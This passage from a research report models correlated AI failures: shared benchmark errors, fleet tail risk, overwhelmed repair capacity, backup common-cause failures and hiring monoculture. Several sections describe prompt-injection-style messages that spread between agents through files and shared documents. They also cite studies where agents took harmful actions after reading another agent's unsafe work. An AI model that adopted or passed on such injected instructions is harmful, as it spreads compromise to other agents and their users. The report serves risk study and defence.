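|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton version of Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton model shows the largest rise, but the two Tulu comparisons are better evidence. The Princeton model started close to the 50 per cent that guessing would achieve, and guesses are uncorrelated.

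These figures need careful interpretation because anything that makes a model repeat itself raises them. If a model fails on question i with probability p_i and its copies answer independently, the correlation between copies equals the variance of p_i across questions divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average failure rate. The correlation is 0 for a model that has a 30 per cent chance of failing on every question, and 1 for an equally accurate model that always fails on 30 per cent of the questions and never on the rest. Lowering the temperature also raises the correlation, which for Llama was 0.54 at a temperature of 1.0 and 0.85 at 0.3.

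Preference training thus made each model more consistent with itself. Begin and colleagues did not measure correlations between different models before and after that stage, so their comparisons do not show whether it makes models from different companies more alike. They also tested only open models of up to 70 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. All the questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to draw out common misconceptions. Models pick up the same misconceptions from the internet, so using this benchmark may raise the correlations.

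### AI forecasters and human forecasters

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three larger commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) estimate the probability of 568 real events from the forecasting website Metaculus that had already been settled. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

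Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. Those figures come from other questions, so the comparison is rough. Some of the correlation is also unavoidable. If two forecasters correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors are identical on every toss and so have a correlation of 1, though neither has made a mistake. But chance can't explain all of the models' errors, because the best model's average squared error was 0.161, compared with 0.084 for the human crowd on Metaculus.

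The models' biases may have come from people. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors followed a similar pattern to those in human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release (a correlation of 0.87, though from only five data points). Spiro also tested whether people had begun to copy the models, using 179 questions that were open both before and after the release. Human forecasts moved towards the models' forecasts, but the crowd's general movement towards the truth explained the shift. The study had a 23 per cent chance of detecting an influence of the size estimated, so it remains uncertain whether people were copying the models.

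### Hard questions make everyone fail

The main objection to these findings is that unrelated systems can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half of all questions are easy, with a failure rate of 10 per cent, and half are hard, with a failure rate of 50 per cent. Two models that answer independently both fail on 1 per cent of the easy questions and 25 per cent of the hard ones, or 13 per cent overall. An analyst who knows only the average failure rate of 30 per cent would expect both to fail on 9 per cent of questions and, on observing 13 per cent, would report a correlation of 0.19 between their failures.

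Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, develop this objection with the same leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used. Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers. They estimate the difficulty of questions with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(a_i·θ_j + d_i),

where θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the question is, a_i is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The researchers fit these values to the data, subtract the predicted results from the actual ones, and measure the correlation between what remains for each pair of models.

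On HELM, the strong positive correlations largely vanished, and some became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, they also shrank, but some structure remained. When Jo and colleagues fitted a more flexible version to the Hugging Face data, the models fell into two clusters, which matched developers and model families better than they matched any subject specialisation. They conclude that the Hugging Face models share errors beyond what difficulty explains.

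For HELM, Jo and colleagues draw no such conclusion, because the method has a serious weakness. It estimates how hard a question is from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, it rates the affected questions as hard. In one experiment, they analysed OpenAI's models alone and found almost no excess correlation, even though one would expect these models to be among the most alike. The correlation appeared once they added other companies' models, which correctly answered some of the questions that OpenAI's models had missed. The excess is therefore hardest to detect where all the available models are most alike. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible account of the questions can explain away any pattern of shared errors.

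*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, working paper, August 2026) reports a similar drop. Zinner compiled past results for 395 models on 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, but the median correlation was −0.018 after an adjustment for difficulty. Zinner also tested ten models on 1,500 new questions, and a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

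The paper deserves limited weight. Zinner published it on a website, Future Shock, without peer review, and lists "Beacon Bot" as the second author. Only about 4 per cent of the possible pairs of models had enough shared results to compare, and others cannot redo the full analysis from the public files. The difficulty adjustment also pushes the typical correlation towards zero. Fitting a difficulty to each question makes the models' leftover errors on that question roughly cancel out, so the median can be near zero even if every model shares a blind spot. The ten-model test is small, but it suggests that the adjustment doesn't remove all of the correlation.

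Kohli allows a better check because 100 people labelled each item, giving a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the models. If the nine models had failed independently, apart from finding the same items hard, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time instead of 72 per cent. How much people disagreed about each item explained only 7 per cent of this gap, or 14 per cent when the items were divided more finely. Even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models' votes were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

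This is the strongest evidence that models share faults of their own, although it comes from classifying short texts. Kohli also estimates that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but that comparison favours people. The answer most of them gave was counted as correct, so the majority could not be wrong on any item.

Models can also fail on the same cases for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that the largest common pattern across 24 models, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters, and that this pattern depended mostly on one very small model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for such habits by shuffling each model's wrong answers among the questions to see how often they would match by chance, but it had too few shared errors to reach a firm result.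 Faulty answer keys can also make every model seem to fail, but in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, removing the 5.5 per cent of items flagged as possibly mislabelled hardly changed the shared error.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, correcting for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, it uses the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question coincide. On average, pairs still shared wrong answers more often than expected. This excess was about half as large for pairs whose ordinary writing differed most in structure as for the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). However, the baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the excess may come from hard questions.

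### Which measure matters for harm

An estimate of harm should use the raw rate at which two systems fail together, without adjusting for the difficulty of the cases, because the reason for a shared failure makes no difference to the people affected. In the example with 100 questions, the second model is right on only 8 of the 20 cases that the first gets wrong, while an independent model would be right on 16. A hospital that relies on the second model as a check would miss 12 of the first model's errors, whether the cases were hard or the models had learned from the same faulty textbook.

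The adjusted figure helps buyers decide whether to pay for a more varied set of systems. If a case is hard for every system they could buy, a second supplier won't help, and it may be better to send such cases to a specialist. If the failure has a cause that only some models share, a different model could catch it. But an adjustment based on today's models can only show what switching between them would achieve. If they all share a blind spot, the adjustment treats the affected cases as hard, even if a person would see the answer at once.

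Diversity among models can also be hard to use, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, for 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of fifteen models gave the right answer. But the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, because the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

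Correlations between pairs of safeguards are not enough to determine how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three systems each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But if the number of failures is always odd, all three fail together one time in four, and if it is always even, they never do.

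Chen directly measured how often 67 AI models all failed on the same competition mathematics problem. This happened on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of AI models predicted 2.3 per cent. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, but the gap between the observed and predicted rates grew steadily as Chen added AI models.

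The format of the test also made a large difference to how often all the models failed together. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, all of them failed on ten. In a large group of models, at least one usually picks the right option by luck. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, so it probably understates how often all systems fail together in ordinary use.

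Benchmarks give every model the same questions, but real deployments often involve different cases. Two dental practices with the same AI receptionist seldom hear from the same caller, so even if both systems would fail on exactly the same calls, they need not fail on the same day. Shared benchmark errors matter most when many systems handle the same case, such as a job application or a news story read by many trading programs. Systems handling different cases can also fail together if something affects them all at once, such as a faulty update or a misleading source they all consult. When Zinner tested one such disturbance by giving the models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent.

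## When does a shared failure make each use riskier?

A faulty update that breaks every copy of a model at once raises the risk of each use only if the failures add harm by happening together. Each failure may do more harm when others happen at the same time, an attack may spread from one AI agent to the next, or a backup may be down when someone needs it. Mathematical models exist for all of these cases, but researchers have measured few of the quantities they use for AI.

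### Why a larger fleet does not average out a shared failure

An insurer of a million unrelated houses can predict its average loss well, because a fire in one house seldom coincides with a fire in the next. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the US Federal Reserve System, prove that the operator of a million AI agents on one model loses much of this benefit. They write the harm from agent k in some period as

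L_k = a_k·M·B + ξ_k.

B equals 1 if a shared failure happens and 0 if it doesn't, M is the size of that failure, a_k is agent k's exposure to it, and ξ_k is the agent's own random harm, which is unrelated to anyone else's. If every a_k is 1, the expected shortfall of the average harm follows in four steps:

1. Averaging over the fleet gives M·B plus the average of all the ξ_k.
2. As the fleet grows, the average of the ξ_k settles at its mean, μ. The term M·B does not shrink, because it is the same for every agent.
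3. In a very large fleet, average harm is therefore μ + M with probability p, the chance of the shared failure, and μ otherwise.
4. Let t be the share of outcomes that count as the worst, such as 0.05. If p is no larger than t, the worst outcomes include every shared failure, which makes up p/t of them. Their average is μ + M·p/t.

The mean is only μ + M·p. If a shared failure of size M = 1 has a probability of p = 0.01, there is no other harm (μ = 0) and t = 0.05, the mean is 0.01 and the expected shortfall is 0.2.

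| Number of agents | Expected shortfall, independent failures | Expected shortfall, one shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.034 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.2 |
| Very large | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With a shared failure, the average harm over ten thousand agents is as uncertain as the harm from one agent. But the floor of 0.2 does not rise with fleet size. Sharing a model removes the benefit of spreading risk across agents, but it does not make each agent more dangerous as the fleet grows.

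Nagaraj and Lee checked the formula by simulating fleets of up to 2,048 agents, with an average individual harm of 0.15 units and a three per cent chance of a shared failure of size 1. The simulated expected shortfall was 0.752, compared with the formula's 0.75, while the mean harm was 0.18. This confirms the algebra but not the inputs, and they name calibration as the main open problem.

The usual remedy is to divide the fleet among several models, but expected shortfall may not reflect the benefit. Suppose the agents are spread evenly over five models, each with an independent one per cent chance of failure. The worst five per cent of outcomes still include every failure, so the expected shortfall stays at 0.2, the same as with one model. With ten models it drops to about 0.11. In the worst one per cent of outcomes, average harm falls from 1 with one model to about 0.5 with two. An operator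 deciding whether to pay for a second supplier should therefore look at more than one part of the tail.

In the derivation, agents do not respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that escalate when others do. If each agent adds a fraction λ of the others' average harm to its own, the fleet's average harm is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), which is 2 when λ is one half. For a given λ, the multiplier is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand, and λ need not change as the fleet grows.

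Giving every agent a different model may not remove the floor. Suppose λ is 0.1 in normal times but 0.6 during a crisis, which occurs three per cent of the time, and each agent has an average individual harm of 0.15. Average harm is then 0.167 in normal times and 0.375 in a crisis. The expected shortfall is 0.292 against a mean of 0.173, even though the agents share no model. We don't know whether AI agents follow each other more closely in a crisis. Nagaraj and Lee cite a trading experiment in which language models followed their own private information 61 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for finance professionals, but the experiment did not compare calm conditions with stressful ones.

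### When there are too few people to repair the damage

Risk per use rises if the people who limit the damage can handle only a limited number of failures at once. Suppose an AI agent pays invoices, and each day there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a fault sends all n of that day's payments to the wrong accounts. Bank staff can recall up to 10,000 payments a day, at a cost of 1 unit each. Any payments they can't recall are lost, at a cost of 10 units each.

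| Payments a day | Damage if the fault occurs | Expected damage a day | Risk per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| 100,000 | 910,000 | 910 | 0.0091 |
| 1 million | 9.91 million | 9,910 | 0.0099 |

Above 10,000 payments, expected daily harm is D(n) = 0.001 × [10,000 + 10(n − 10,000)], or 0.01n − 90. Dividing by n gives a risk per use of 0.01 − 90/n, which rises and levels off towards 0.01. The scale elasticity jumps from 1 to 10 when staff run out of capacity, then falls to 1.10 at 100,000 payments and 1.01 at a million. An assessor with data only from 100,000 payments upwards would see harm rise almost in proportion to the number of payments, and might never suspect that the risk per use had been about a ninth as high in the pilot.

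If payments instead went astray independently, each with the same 0.1 per cent chance, a million payments would produce about 1,000 errors a day, give or take a few dozen. Staff could recall all of them, and risk per use would stay at 0.001. Independent errors would use up the staff's capacity to recall payments at about ten million payments a day, whereas a shared fault does so at 10,000.

This result depends on staffing staying fixed while use grows. If the bank always employed enough people to recall a tenth of the day's payments, a shared fault would cost 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.1 units per payment at any scale. Risk per use would be high, at 0.0091, but constant. A forecast therefore needs to include growth in the capacity to respond as well as growth in use.

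Timing matters too, because staff who can't handle 100,000 errors in one morning might manage them over a fortnight. Markets can also absorb only so many sales at once. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes a simulation in which 400 AI agents reacted to a false headline. They crashed the price in every run when they traded on a common cycle, but in 13 per cent of runs when each traded on its own cycle.

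Nagaraj and Lee describe limited capacity with an index that subtracts the harm that controls can prevent or reverse from the harm that agents can do. In their example, an agent can do 1 unit of harm in normal use, and its controls can prevent or reverse 1.5. On a calm day, only 0.3 of the possible harm is active and all the controls work, so the index is 0.3 − 1.5 = −1.2 and there is spare capacity. In a crisis, the active harm rises to 2.2, and reviewers are so busy that only 40 per cent of the controls work, which reduces their capacity to 0.6. The index is then 2.2 − 0.6 = 1.6, which is the amount of harm that the controls can't prevent or reverse.

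This index does not by itself make risk per use rise with scale. Both quantities describe a single agent, and how well the controls work depends only on whether there is a crisis, so doubling the fleet doubles the index. The elasticity would exceed 1 only if the controls weakened as more agents needed attention at once. That is plausible for human review, but the weights in the example and the costs in the invoice example are illustrative. To estimate them for AI, researchers would need records of how the loss per case changed with the size of past failures.

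Extra staff also can't help when harm is irreversible. If an agent deletes the only copy of a company's records, repair crews can't recover them, whether one other company or a thousand lost theirs the same morning. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, checks made after an irreversible action don't change the expected-shortfall floor. The operator has to remove the agent's ability to delete the records or expose fewer agents to the shared fault.

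### How one compromised agent becomes many

A fault in a shared model strikes all its users at once, but some failures travel. An agent that has accepted a malicious instruction may pass it to other agents in a message or a file. Suppose a compromised agent has c contacts and compromises each of them with probability q. On average it then compromises β = cq others, each of those compromises about β more, and the expected total from one starting point is

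1 + β + β² + β³ + …

If β is below 1, the sum is 1/(1 − β), which is 2 agents when β is 0.5 and 10 when β is 0.9. If β is above 1, each round tends to be larger than the one before, and the spread slows only when few uncompromised agents are left. The threshold for large outbreaks is therefore one onward transmission per compromised agent.

The same reasoning gives their size. Let S be the share of agents that a large outbreak reaches. The average agent would receive βS transmissions from that group. If contacts are random, the chance of receiving none is e^(−βS), and this must equal the share that escapes, 1 − S. So

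S = 1 − e^(−βS).

When β is 1 or less, the only solution is zero.

Nagaraj and Lee apply this standard result from epidemic theory to a fleet of agents. Market share matters if an attack works on only one model. Suppose each agent has eight contacts, and an attack succeeds against a contact on the same model 25 per cent of the time. If a share x of all agents use that model, a compromised agent has 8x contacts that it can infect, so β = 8x × 0.25 = 2x.

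| Share of agents on the model | β | Share of those agents reached | Share of all agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.5 | near zero | near zero |
| 50% | 1.0 | near zero | near zero |
| 60% | 1.2 | 31% | 19% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 58% | 44% |
| 100% | 2.0 | 80% | 80% |

Large outbreaks become possible once the share passes 50 per cent, but they are not certain, since the first few compromised agents may infect no others. In this model, the chance that one compromised agent starts a large outbreak equals the share the outbreak reaches, so at a 75 per cent share about 42 per cent of attempts die out early. Risk also rises before the threshold. One compromised agent leads to a total of two at a 25 per cent share, and to ten at 45 per cent.

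The number of agents affects risk separately from market share. Suppose each agent has a one-in-a-million chance per day of being the first to accept a malicious instruction. When β is 0.5, each first case leads to two compromised agents on average, so the daily risk per agent is two in a million in a fleet of any size. When β is 2 and there are 1,000 agents, the chance of a first case is one in 1,000 per day. A first case becomes a large outbreak 80 per cent of the time, and a large outbreak reaches 80 per cent of the agents, so the daily risk per agent is about 0.06 per cent. With 10,000 agents, first cases are ten times as frequent, and the daily risk per agent rises to about 0.6 per cent.

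A use that starts an outbreak can harm more users in a larger fleet, which raises its marginal risk. Ten times as many agents produce a hundred times the total harm, an elasticity of 2. This scaling holds until outbreaks are so frequent that new ones mostly hit agents that are already compromised.

Dividing the 10,000 agents into ten isolated groups of 1,000 would bring each agent's daily risk back to 0.06 per cent. Nagaraj and Lee point out that this works only if an outbreak starts in one place. An attacker who can compromise an agent in every group bypasses the barriers.

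They also warn against counting only technical connections, such as shared passwords. An agent may carry out a harmful request because another agent made it sound legitimate. If each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.8 others through technical attacks and another 0.4 through persuasion, the total is 1.2. That is above the threshold of 1 and enough for an outbreak that reaches 31 per cent of the fleet. The two figures can be added only if a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical attack. If it can pass on only the persuasive message, both routes stay below the threshold and there is no large outbreak.

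### Do attacks stay within one model?

The link between market share and the threshold assumes that attacks fail against other models. Suppose half the agents use one model and half use another, and an attack passes between models half as often as within one. A compromised agent then infects an average of 1.5 others (4 × 25 per cent + 4 × 12.5 per cent), and a large outbreak reaches 58 per cent of all agents. In the table above, which leaves out spread between models, this population would be exactly at the threshold.

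*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect attacks to spread across model families. The researchers gave groups of agents tasks in programming, hiring and peer review, and varied which model played which role. Mixing models from different families produced less diverse behaviour than one might have hoped, though the study measured shared failures rather than the spread of an attack.

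*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or perform an action and then to persuade others. Messages developed against Claude Haiku 4.5 usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, a model from another company. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company as Haiku, refused them completely. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. The risk therefore depends on the share of agents susceptible to a given attack, which can be larger or smaller than the market share of any one model or company.

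### Measured rates of spread

Papadopoulos and colleagues measured q by having agents meet in pairs, exchange messages and then lose their chat history, so that only what they had saved to files remained. The researchers infected the first agent in a chain themselves, and it converted 61 per cent of the agents it met. Later agents converted 55 per cent if they had saved the message in the file that sets out their goals, and 17 per cent if they had saved it elsewhere. At 55 per cent, two meetings per infected agent are enough to pass the threshold.

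The rate depended heavily on the setting. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. When the researchers tried a simulated social network, where unrelated posts competed for attention, their original method failed to produce a message that spread. They also searched Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts but no sign of very successful spread. So a rate measured in private conversations can't simply be multiplied by the number of contacts an agent has on a busy platform.

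*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured the product of contacts and transmission directly. Its simulated assistants worked for different people and did not communicate directly, but their users exchanged documents. In groups of 30 assistants running on the same model, each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others. This number later fell below 1 as fewer uninfected assistants remained. The outbreaks reached 60 to 100 per cent of the group, depending on the model.

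In smaller groups, the researchers measured exposure and adoption separately. An assistant that read an infected document adopted its instruction 69 to 100 per cent of the time, but only 18 to 55 per cent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, so exposure limited the spread more than adoption did. The spread was also very uneven. In the groups of 30, over half of the infected assistants infected no others, and the most active fifth caused 69 per cent of the transmissions. The formula for S assumes random contacts, so it would describe such a network poorly. If a few widely read documents cause most of the spread, checking those first could reduce it more than a general cut in use would.

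Other experiments cover parts of the process:

- Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, gave agents a record of another agent's unsafe work and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups and 20 scenarios, agents took the harmful action in 40 to 95 per cent of cases, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. The researchers supplied the record themselves, so the rates assume exposure, and they did not observe a self-sustaining chain.
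- *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* uses a much lower measured success rate, 10.7 per cent, which puts the threshold at about ten contacts.
- *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) estimated that a false claim led to 1.08 further ones in a group of mixed models, and to 0.81 after the researchers introduced a defence that adjusts how far agents trust each other. A modest change can matter a great deal this close to 1.
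- *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted a model of spread to the movement of a harmless codeword among five agents over five rounds. A network that small can't show whether an outbreak would stay local or reach most of a large population.

Experiments therefore support transmission rates from about one in ten to nearly certain. The example's eight contacts and one-in-a-million chance of a first case are illustrative. Real values for both would have to come from deployments, as would the rate at which operators find and repair compromised agents. Repair lowers β by shortening the time in which an agent can infect others, so a fleet with an onward rate of 1.5 in a simulation without repair might have a rate below 1 in practice.

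### Backups that fail together

An organisation can protect itself against a failed AI system by keeping a second one ready. The protection this gives depends on how often both are down at once. Nuclear engineers have long dealt with the same question for pumps, valves and control systems, and often use the beta-factor model. As *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) explains, the model divides each component's failures into independent ones and those with a common cause that disables the whole group. The beta factor is the fraction with a common cause, written b here to distinguish it from the β of an outbreak.

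If each of two systems fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about

b·p + [(1 − b)·p]².

Two systems can be down at the same time because they share a failure or because independent failures coincide. Suppose each system is down 1 per cent of the time and a tenth of its failures are shared. Shared failures take both systems down 0.1 per cent of the time, and independent failures coincide 0.9 per cent squared, or about 0.008 per cent, of the time. Both systems are therefore down at the same time about 0.108 per cent of the time, roughly eleven times the 0.01 per cent expected if all their failures were independent.

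Shared failures multiply the rate of double failures by a larger factor when the systems are more reliable. If each system were down only 0.1 per cent of the time, with a tenth of failures still shared, both would be down at once about a hundred times as often as independence predicts. Improving each system separately reduces the total number of double failures, but a larger share of the rest have a common cause.

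A shared failure makes each use riskier at larger scale only if b, the chance that the backup fails when the main system does, rises with scale. This can happen if a model's growing market share makes it more likely that both systems run on that model. Suppose each system fails one per cent of the time, and organisations choose two suppliers without asking which model each one uses. One model has a large market share, and many small ones divide the rest. Suppose also that b is 50 per cent for two products on the leading model and 5 per cent for any other pair. If the leading model has a 20 per cent share, 4 per cent of organisations use it for both systems, and the average chance of a double failure is about 0.07 per cent. At an 80 per cent share, 64 per cent of organisations use it for both, and the chance is about 0.34 per cent. The risk of losing both systems more than quadruples, although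 each system fails no more often than before.

Those two values of b come from general engineering practice. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1 to 10 per cent as typical for well-designed backup equipment, with higher values when components share their surroundings, design or maintenance. It treats 5 per cent as realistic and 50 per cent as a stress case. The nearest measurements for AI are correlations between different models' benchmark errors, which were around 0.4 in several studies. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.4 would mean a b of about 40 per cent, far above the usual range for equipment. But the models in those studies failed much more often than 1 per cent of the time, and the correlation may be different for rare failures. Benchmarks also don't cover outages, which can affect two products that use the same data centre even if their models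 have nothing in common.

The estimated benefit of adding a third system depends on the failure model. If every common-cause failure disables the whole group, as the beta-factor model assumes, a third system lowers the chance of total failure only from 0.108 to 0.100 per cent. If the systems failed independently, it would lower the chance from one in 10,000 to one in a million. But a common cause might disable only two of the three, for example because the third runs on a different AI model. The alpha-factor model allows for this by using separate fractions for failures that involve exactly one, two or three systems. Those fractions are hard to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails in total but very little about how many others fail with it.

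The estimate is harder for software because identical copies contain the same bugs and can fail on the same input. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of digital control systems in nuclear power plants, derives beta factors partly from ratings of how the systems are designed and run, with upper and lower limits taken from earlier literature. An assessor could rate two AI products similarly by asking whether they share a model, cloud provider, data source or update schedule.

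An operator could also run both products side by side and count the failures. At the rates in the example, each product would fail in about 100 of 10,000 cases, but both would fail in only about eleven. That would be enough to show that the failures aren't independent, but not enough to estimate b precisely. The operator would also have to restart the count whenever either supplier switched to a new model.

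## What changes when many decision-makers use the same system?

If one company's screening program wrongly rejects a good job applicant, another company can still hire them, unless it uses the same program. As more employers adopt the same program, each of its errors can therefore do more harm, even if the error rate stays the same.

### Five employers

Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 20 per cent of good applicants. If s of the employers share one screening system, an applicant gets the same result from those s employers, while the other 5 − s err independently. The shared system rejects a good applicant with probability 0.2, and the other employers all do so with probability 0.2^(5 − s). The chance that all five reject the applicant is therefore 0.2 × 0.2^(5 − s), or 0.2^(6 − s).

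| Employers sharing the system | Chance that all five reject a good applicant | Chance that a wrongful rejection by the shared system leaves the applicant with nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.032% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4% |
| 4 | 4% | 20% |
| 5 | 20% | 100% |

Each further adopter multiplies both chances by five. In every row, an audit of any single employer would find the same 20 per cent error rate, and good applicants suffer an average of one wrongful rejection each. The fifth adopter raises the chance of total exclusion by 16 percentage points without making more mistakes than before. Almost all of that harm arises because the fifth employer no longer gives a separate chance to applicants whom the others wrongly rejected.

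The average number of offers also stays the same, at four per good applicant. With five independent systems, about 33 per cent of good applicants get all five offers. With one shared system, 80 per cent do and the rest get none. Sharing is harmful here only because, to someone who can accept one job, the first offer is worth much more than the fifth.

### When a better algorithm leads to worse hires

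*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing a more accurate algorithm can lower the overall quality of employers' hires. Employers who accept some exclusion in return for more accurate decisions might therefore still make worse hires as a group.

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, without knowing the candidates' true values. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use an algorithm's ranking. The human evaluators are equally accurate and err independently. The algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

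In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models they use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Suppose three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the factor is 2 for the human evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm. The evaluators then put the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time and the algorithm 60 per cent. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

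| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, but when both use it, each gets 1.239, compared with 1.241 when both use their own evaluators. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that candidate, whereas a firm with a separate evaluator might still hire them. The second firm to adopt the algorithm gains about 0.012 and lowers its rival's result by about 0.043.

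Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under two conditions:

- A fresh look helps. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on the same list.
- A weaker rival helps. The firm that hires second gets a better candidate on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

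The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator. A firm whose rival uses the algorithm then prefers its own evaluator, because an independent evaluation is an advantage. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, the firm eventually becomes indifferent between the two. At that point, switching to its own evaluator would not hurt the firm, and it would gain if its rival switched too, because a firm benefits when its rival evaluates less accurately. Both firms would therefore be better off if neither used the algorithm. This remains true if the algorithm is very slightly more accurate, even though both firms then strictly prefer to use it.

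The conditions always hold in the Mallows model. They also hold for three candidates if each ranking comes from adding bell-curve errors to the candidates' true values. Sharing has no effect in Plackett–Luce, another standard model, because choosing the next name on a shared list is equivalent to ranking the remaining candidates afresh. With some kinds of error and larger pools of candidates, sharing can even help. The gain from a much more accurate algorithm also outweighs the loss of independence.

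The losses in the paper's examples are small. One is about 4 per cent, and another, with three firms, is a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 per firm. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove a limit on the loss for any number of firms and ranking sources. When firms choose their sources freely, the total value of their hires is at least half of the best achievable total, because if it were lower, enough good candidates would remain for some firm to gain by switching source.

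The guarantee requires that no hire has negative value and that each source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If bias makes a source consistently rank some candidates in the wrong order, the loss can be far larger. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give cases in which workers may cost more than they produce and sharing a source turns a total gain into a loss.

### Rejection by every system

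Evidence that commercial systems fail the same people predates today's chatbots. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of nine commercial systems on eleven datasets from 2020 to 2022. Three recognised spoken commands, three judged emotions in faces and three classified the sentiment of texts. On one set of recordings, the three speech systems failed 21.7, 25.9 and 47.2 per cent of the time. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

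Updates to the systems did little to help the people whom every system had failed. Cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10 per cent of those it did correct. On one dataset, an update to Amazon's system fixed 78 failures shared by all three systems and created 78 new ones. Some of this is probably because some cases are harder than others, which Toups and colleagues deliberately did not adjust for.

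The largest study of real hiring decisions, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. All the employers used the same vendor, pymetrics, which scores applicants on how they play online games. On average, pymetrics advised against 41.8 per cent of applications, and the researchers count this advice as a rejection because employers seldom considered those applicants further. Of people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent were rejected from all of them, compared with about 3 per cent if every position had rejected 41.8 per cent of applications independently. Of those who applied to ten, 4 per cent were rejected from all of them, compared with about 0.02 per cent under the same assumption.

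Most employers had their own pymetrics model, but the models used much the same information. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and the vendor reused an applicant's results for 330 days. One poor set of results could therefore count against an applicant at many companies. The researchers also had the vendor run 939 applicants through 495 models. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of the models. But if people applied only to positions that shared applicants with their earlier choices, they would need 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 per cent, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

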